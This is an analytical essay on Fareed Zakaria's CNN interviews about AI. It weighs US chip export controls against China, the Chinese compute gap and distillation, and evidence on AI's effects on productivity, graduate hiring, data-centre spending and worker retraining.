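Mallaby had recently returned from China when he discussed Anthropic's Mythos model with Zakaria on April 26, 2026. Zakaria summarized an article by Mallaby as saying that the chip restrictions had failed and then backfired. Mallaby agreed only in part, replying, "There's a bit of that." He said the controls had encouraged China to make its own chips, but it was "still not great at that". China's models, he said, were very good and probably no more than six months behind the American ones.

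He was more concerned that a government treating China as the villain might forget that it also needs China's help against terrorists and criminals. The same attitude is an obstacle to Geoffrey Hinton's hope that rival states would cooperate against the existential threat from AI.

History suggests that the obstacle is not always decisive. In the 1960s, the decade Mallaby uses in his nuclear comparison, Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. The United States and the Soviet Union still signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, because both feared the spread of nuclear weapons more than they resented each other.

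Recent events show some strain. In November 2026 President Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed one set of chip restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Yet the administration issued a new rule against China on the day he left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time that year. The two governments can evidently talk while the controls are in force, but it is less clear whether they can agree on anything as difficult as the misuse of AI.

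### The gap in computing power

None of the three guests defended the controls, and Zakaria's question about the Chinese military came closest to the case for them. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by Mallaby's institute, the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a strong version of that case. It argues that even if Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, raised its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not make half as much as Nvidia. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. On this view, the controls are worthwhile even if Chinese AI keeps improving, because they keep China short of computing power it cannot yet produce itself.

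The United States has moved slightly toward Huang's position. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, in January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would deny licenses for the H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. Sellers must show, among other things, that enough of the chips are available for American buyers.

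Research by Epoch AI supports the claim that China is short of chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of the largest in the country. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They estimated the site's computing power at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much, and would still have about eight times as much if the Huawei site were at the top of that range.

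The gap in total production is even wider than the gap between single sites, which could mislead because a country might spread its chips over many smaller ones. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. A major bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

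"Backfired" is too strong for what the controls have done to China's computing power. Some evidence does support Huang. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. But China's efforts to make its own chips began years before the AI boom, so the controls can at most have accelerated them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that Chinese developers will probably still prefer Western chips for training when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. That means Huang could still win these customers, but also that the controls deny them something they badly want.

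Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, though outsiders don't know how much more, because Chinese companies also smuggle in American chips or rent them abroad. The November 2026 rule, aimed at renting, requires foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies to identify their users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, saying that information from the US government left it confident he posed no national security risk.

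### The gap in models

The gap in models is much smaller. In *AI*, a newsletter post from late November, Parekh (2026) estimated the American lead at three to six months and expected it to grow to nine. This is one commentator's estimate, but it is close to Mallaby's. Schmidt was right that the two-year lead had shrunk dramatically, but he declared it over too soon.

Distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, is part of the answer to his question about how China did it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with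 another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The American model has to solve a hard problem only once, and the Chinese team can then reuse the solution. This saves computing power, so distillation weakens the export controls even if no chips reach China.

Sources disagree about how much of the narrowing distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Each side has an interest in its answer. The documents show that distillation is common, but not how many months it saved. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, so the official's account is hard to accept as a full explanation.

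Distillation also affects Schmidt's argument about being first. It helps a follower stay close, but a developer who learns from a rival's answers will find it hard to overtake that rival. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned of becoming dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Distillation works only while the follower can query the leader's models. If an American company built a self-improving system and kept it private, Chinese developers would have no answers to copy, and their shortage of chips would matter much more.

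## Interviews on jobs, productivity and the cost of AI

Zakaria closed the November 24, 2024 edition, which also included Schmidt's warning about China, with a more cheerful Last Look. He told viewers who felt gloomy about the economy that American productivity was rising again. A worker who builds 100 cars one year and 102 the next has become 2 percent more productive. By Zakaria's figures, national productivity grew 2.3 percent a year in the 1990s, 2.8 percent in the 2000s and 1.1 percent in the 2010s, and had grown 2.6 percent a year since the pandemic.

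He did not credit AI with the recovery. He pointed to the businesses people had started after quitting their jobs, to remote work, and to a tight labor market and high interest rates that made companies do more with less. Few companies had adopted AI yet, so he thought most of its benefit was still to come. Goldman Sachs had estimated that widespread adoption could add 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade.

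That would leave output per worker about 16 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The gain would be large but not unprecedented, closer to a second internet boom than to the self-improving machines Schmidt had described ten minutes earlier. Added to the slow growth of the 2010s, the forecast increase would bring annual growth in output per worker to 2.6 percent, slightly less than Zakaria's figure for the 2000s.

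Productivity also rises when a company builds the same number of cars with fewer workers. Zakaria came close to saying this when he borrowed commentator Scott Galloway's phrase "corporate Ozempic" to describe AI as a drug that slims down a company's workforce while new AI businesses create jobs elsewhere. He acknowledged that some people would suffer but predicted "a new era of broad prosperity". Productivity figures don't measure who gets the money, and Hinton had worried in 2023 that the rich would get most of it.

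### Huang on running out of ideas

In the interview CNN aired on July 13, 2025, Zakaria told Jensen Huang that Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected a "massacre of white-collar jobs". Amodei himself had been more specific that May, when he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent.

Huang replied that productivity gains lead to job losses "if the world runs out of ideas". A company that can do its work with half the staff may dismiss the other half or put them to work on something it could not afford before. He said productivity and employment had risen together for 300 years. He expected AI to change everybody's job, destroy some jobs and create many. He added that the world was short of 30 to 40 million skilled workers and that robots could fill the gap.

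Zakaria suggested that AI would presumably supply more ideas, and Huang agreed. But new ideas create jobs only if people are needed to carry them out. A power loom could weave but not keep accounts, so a weaver's children could become clerks. A machine that could do most mental work could also do most of the new jobs its ideas made possible. Huang's history is good evidence about machines that replace one skill at a time, but weaker evidence about AI if it becomes as general as its developers intend.

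Zakaria also mentioned an MIT study in which, as he described it, people who had relied on AI did worst on later mental tasks. Huang, who had not read it, said he used AI to learn things he didn't know and had several models criticize one another's answers. This approach is sensible for Huang, who has run a company for three decades and can often tell when an answer is bad, but junior employees learn to tell partly by doing the routine work that AI now does for them.

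### Hao on spending and energy

By the fall of 2025, Huang's customers were spending so much on data centers that Zakaria began his October 26 interview with the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, by discussing the effect on the whole economy. He said AI spending made up more than 40 percent of that year's growth in US GDP, and that the Harvard economist Jason Furman put the share at 90 percent for the latest quarter. These figures count what companies spend on building even if they never earn it back, and Hao thought they would not.

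Hao worried most about energy. She said OpenAI and Meta had each planned facilities the size of Manhattan, one of which would use as much energy as New York City. She cited a McKinsey report estimating that new data centers would need twice as much energy as California in a conservative scenario and six times as much in a faster one. She said most of that energy would come from fossil fuels, which also pollute the air nearby. Her example was Colossus, the Memphis supercomputer that Elon Musk's company uses to train its Grok model, which was powered by 35 methane gas turbines.

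The number of turbines may have been out of date. An environmental group had counted 35 from the air that spring, and in July the county issued a permit for 15. Her complaint about air quality did not depend on the exact number, because the company had run turbines for months before it had a permit.

"We are in a huge bubble that is going to pop," she said. The companies planned to spend trillions of dollars over the next few years but had revenue in the tens of billions. She said OpenAI would turn to advertising because ordinary people would not pay for subscriptions and businesses were no longer taking them up. But even Google, which has one of the most successful advertising businesses in history, had earned less than $300 billion from ads the year before.

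Hao compared several years of future spending with current revenue, which is a fair test only if revenue stays small, and it has not. According to *Fortune*'s *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in that quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. At that rate, one company would take in $68 billion a year, so Hao was wrong that customers would not pay. She was right about advertising, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT early in 2026.

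The same accounts don't settle her main charge. Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million was small beside its revenue, and most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on convertible notes. Its spending commitments are more worrying. They total roughly $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Quarterly revenue growth had slowed from 144 percent to 47 percent. If even the slower rate held for a year, revenue would more than quadruple and the commitments would look manageable, but if growth stalls, Anthropic will owe far more than it can earn.

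Hao's and Amodei's fears are hard to reconcile. Customers will pay trillions for AI only if it earns or saves them more than that, and for many office businesses the largest possible saving is on wages. If AI is a bubble because customers get little out of it, white-collar jobs are safer than Amodei thinks. Both Hao and Amodei could be right if AI replaced workers while competition kept its price too low for developers to recover their costs. Hao hinted at this when she called AI "commoditized", meaning that one company's product is much like another's, but the conversation moved on.

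### Thompson on graduates

On May 24, 2026, CNN broadcast an interview with Derek Thompson, host of the podcast *Plain English*, about whether AI was keeping new graduates out of work. Unemployment among recent graduates had been around 6 percent for a year. Thompson said it was higher than in the general population for the first time in the roughly three decades of New York Federal Reserve data. The change came around 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

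Zakaria pointed out that the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and that recent graduates are more likely to be looking than older people, some of whom have given up. Thompson therefore turned to the employment rate, the share of people who have a job. That rate had fallen as much for young people without degrees as for graduates.

The two groups do different work. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026), about 63 percent of employed young graduates have professional, management, business or financial jobs, compared with 17 percent of young people without degrees. If AI were taking office jobs, graduates should have suffered more. Thompson pointed instead to a cause that would affect both groups, interest rates, which the Federal Reserve also began raising in 2022. When borrowing costs more, companies hire less, so newcomers struggle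 to find work even though people who already have jobs mostly keep them.

His comparison was never a clean test, because nearly a quarter of young workers without degrees are in sales or office support, where AI can also replace them. By September the comparison looked even weaker. The Burning Glass Institute's *In the news* page lists a *Wall Street Journal* story from that month on how well Americans without degrees were doing in the job market. Later that month, in *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads*, Palmer (2026) reported new data on recent graduates, especially in computer science, and said AI had made their job market as tough as one in a major recession.

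The best test of Thompson's view came in November, in a report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers projected the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs forward to the present and found the country 1.5 million jobs short of that trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall came from companies not hiring rather than from layoffs.

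This supports Thompson's account of a low-hiring economy but weakens his explanation of it. High interest rates usually hurt construction and manufacturing early, so they do not easily explain why office jobs shrank while other jobs grew. But AI can hardly have started the decline either, since it began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers named interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes. They were less careful in their subtitle, listed on the Burning Glass Institute's research page, where they wrote that AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

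Job advertisements are better evidence for that subtitle. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it hardly changed in the broader economy. McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* cites Anthropic research that also pointed to slower hiring of young people into some jobs exposed to AI.

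Remote work may also have contributed to the rise in young graduates' unemployment. New York Fed economists estimated that it accounted for much of the increase, McKinsey Quarterly reports, because novices are harder to train at a distance. Zakaria had listed remote work among the causes of higher productivity in his 2024 Last Look, and it may have had both effects.

AI therefore probably explains some of the weakness in graduate hiring, but nobody has shown how much. The losses so far are relatively small, as 700,000 jobs is about 2 percent of white-collar employment. Huang can point out that total employment rose, but that does little to help a graduate who trained for an office job.

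For the longer term, Thompson compared the tractor with the digital spreadsheet. The tractor did the horse's whole job, and the number of working horses in America fell by 99 percent. The spreadsheet made calculation easier, and people found so many new uses for calculation that white-collar work grew. Someone in the 1970s who knew only about tractors would have wrongly predicted the end of office work.

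Whether AI is more like the spreadsheet or the tractor depends partly on demand. If AI halves the time a report takes, the number of people writing reports rises only if customers want more than twice as many. It also depends on how much of the task is left for people. Spreadsheets needed someone to set them up and interpret the results, and many bookkeeping clerks still lost their jobs. An AI agent that can write the whole report is closer to the tractor. Thompson asked viewers to keep both possibilities in mind, which is reasonable, but spreadsheets are a less reassuring precedent than they were before such agents existed.

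He and Zakaria agreed that a degree still pays, perhaps by $1 million over a lifetime. That estimate is based on people who built their careers before AI, so it may not hold for the class of 2026. Zakaria's next guest, the *New York Times* reporter Jodi Kantor, was more open about the uncertainty. She recalled that when she was in school, everyone advised learning Japanese. She told young people to develop a craft and apply it to something society will need, and described a young woman who lost her brother to an overdose and now does research on addiction. The advice is sound, but Kantor's example is someone who found a job, so it doesn't show how likely others are to find one.

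### Padhi on slow adoption

Zakaria conducted two interviews about AI and work in the edition broadcast on August 16, 2026. The first was with Asutosh Padhi, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey who advises chief executives on AI. Padhi called AI a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy, and said such technologies take decades to yield benefits. He put the time at 75 years for electricity, 50 for computers and 25 for mobile phones and the internet.

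Electricity's benefits were delayed because factory owners at first just replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, which gained them little. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. Companies may have to reorganize in a similar way before AI helps them much. But Padhi's figures give little reason to expect a long wait, because each delay is 25 years shorter than the one before, and continuing the series would give AI no delay.

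He described adoption by companies as "broad but shallow". He said about 88 percent of American companies used AI, about 30 percent were starting to benefit, and only 6 percent had seen a really meaningful difference. The 88 percent figure comes from a McKinsey survey of respondents around the world, not just in the United States. It includes companies that use AI in only one part of the business, which is a low threshold. The threshold for the 6 percent is higher but still modest. McKinsey's *AI transformers versus tinkerers* defines "high performers" as companies that attribute at least 5 percent of their operating profit to AI.

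McKinsey's newer survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), mostly supports him. In it, 37 percent of respondents reported some effect on their company's operating profit, almost the same share as the year before. But companies' use of AI is getting deeper. According to ICT Business' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns*, 44 percent of organizations using AI were scaling it across the company, up from 38 percent. This increase also counts against Hao's remark that businesses had stopped adopting AI.

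Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Profits could still be flat if people overestimate the time they save or spend it on work that brings in nothing. Competition may also force companies to pass the savings on to customers, which would benefit the economy without raising profits. The survey data don't show which explanation is right, so they don't settle whether Goldman's forecast is correct. McKinsey has a commercial interest too, because chief executives who have bought AI and seen no return are likely clients.

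Padhi saw little evidence of sweeping job losses. In software, where companies have adopted AI most, entry-level openings had fallen while total jobs kept growing. This is more consistent with the Burning Glass finding about who gets hired than with Amodei's forecast.

### Raimondo's experiments

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, followed Padhi. Her father had worked at the Bulova watch factory in Rhode Island for almost 30 years when the company moved the jobs to China. He was 56 and wanted, as he put it, a bridge to another chapter of work. She believed AI would eventually create more jobs than it destroyed, but feared the transition would bring a second wave of the same bitterness.

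Raimondo had founded RAISE US in June with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. She told Zakaria it had raised $600 million, much of it from companies, to test new ways to help workers in a few states. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) lists Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah as the first states, and says the programs will be judged by whether workers find and keep good jobs.

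One of her proposals was wage insurance, which she did not have time to explain. It pays part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. If a call center worker who earned $60,000 finds a job at $40,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year for a limited period. Unlike unemployment benefits, it rewards people for going back to work. The federal government once ran a small wage insurance program for workers over 50 who had lost their jobs to imports, people like Raimondo's father.

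But wage insurance does nothing for people who were never hired. Three months later, her own group's report found that the missing white-collar workers are people who were never hired. Her other proposal, a year of service for entry-level workers, suits them better. It could give them the experience employers want, but that would help only if employers are hiring when the year ends.

*Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) supports her worry about the transition. It agrees with Huang in forecasting that the United States could create more jobs over the next decade than it automates, but it also estimates that about 11 million people may have to leave declining occupations, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Many of the new jobs would be in healthcare and construction, and most growing jobs require a license or other credential. Divided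 among 11 million people, $600 million comes to about $55 each. That is enough for experiments, which is all Raimondo claimed, but governments would have to pay for anything larger.

Raimondo's backers include companies that sell AI. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the partners. Raimondo said companies gave because double-digit unemployment would be bad for business. They would also suffer if voters demanded a tax on AI to pay for retraining, but Zakaria did not ask whether the donations were meant to prevent that. He asked how she would get Republican states to cooperate, and teased her about running for office.

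### Zakaria at Bard College

Padhi told Zakaria that judgment and trust would be the most valuable human qualities in a world of capable AI. Zakaria had already given his own answer that spring in a graduation speech at Bard College, and CNN aired a version of it as the Last Look on May 31, 2026. Graduates elsewhere had been heckling speakers who mentioned AI, so he invited his audience to get the booing out of the way.

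He began with energy use. A human brain weighs three pounds and runs on about 20 watts, while training an advanced model can take hundreds of millions of watts. The contrast is real but exaggerated, because many people share a trained model. Training at 200 million watts for three months uses about as much energy as 120,000 human brains do in their first twenty years, but a popular chatbot serves many more than 120,000 people.

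Most of the speech was about imperfection. Zakaria described kintsugi, the Japanese practice of mending broken pottery with gold so that the cracks show. He said no efficient program would have designed Venice, and that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony moves listeners partly because they know its composer was almost completely deaf. He feared that people would try to become more like machines, optimizing their sleep and polishing their résumés. He wanted them to respond to AI by becoming "more fully human" instead of competing with it on its own terms.

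Zakaria's argument is a persuasive account of what people value in one another, and it doesn't depend on AI's limitations. Even if a machine wrote a better symphony, listeners might still care more about Beethoven's. But most graduates will have to compete with AI on results for at least part of their working lives, because results are what employers usually pay for. The argument applies best where the customer wants a person, as in nursing, teaching or live music. It applies much less to someone hoping to start as a junior analyst, because the employer may not care whether a person or AI prepares the spreadsheet.
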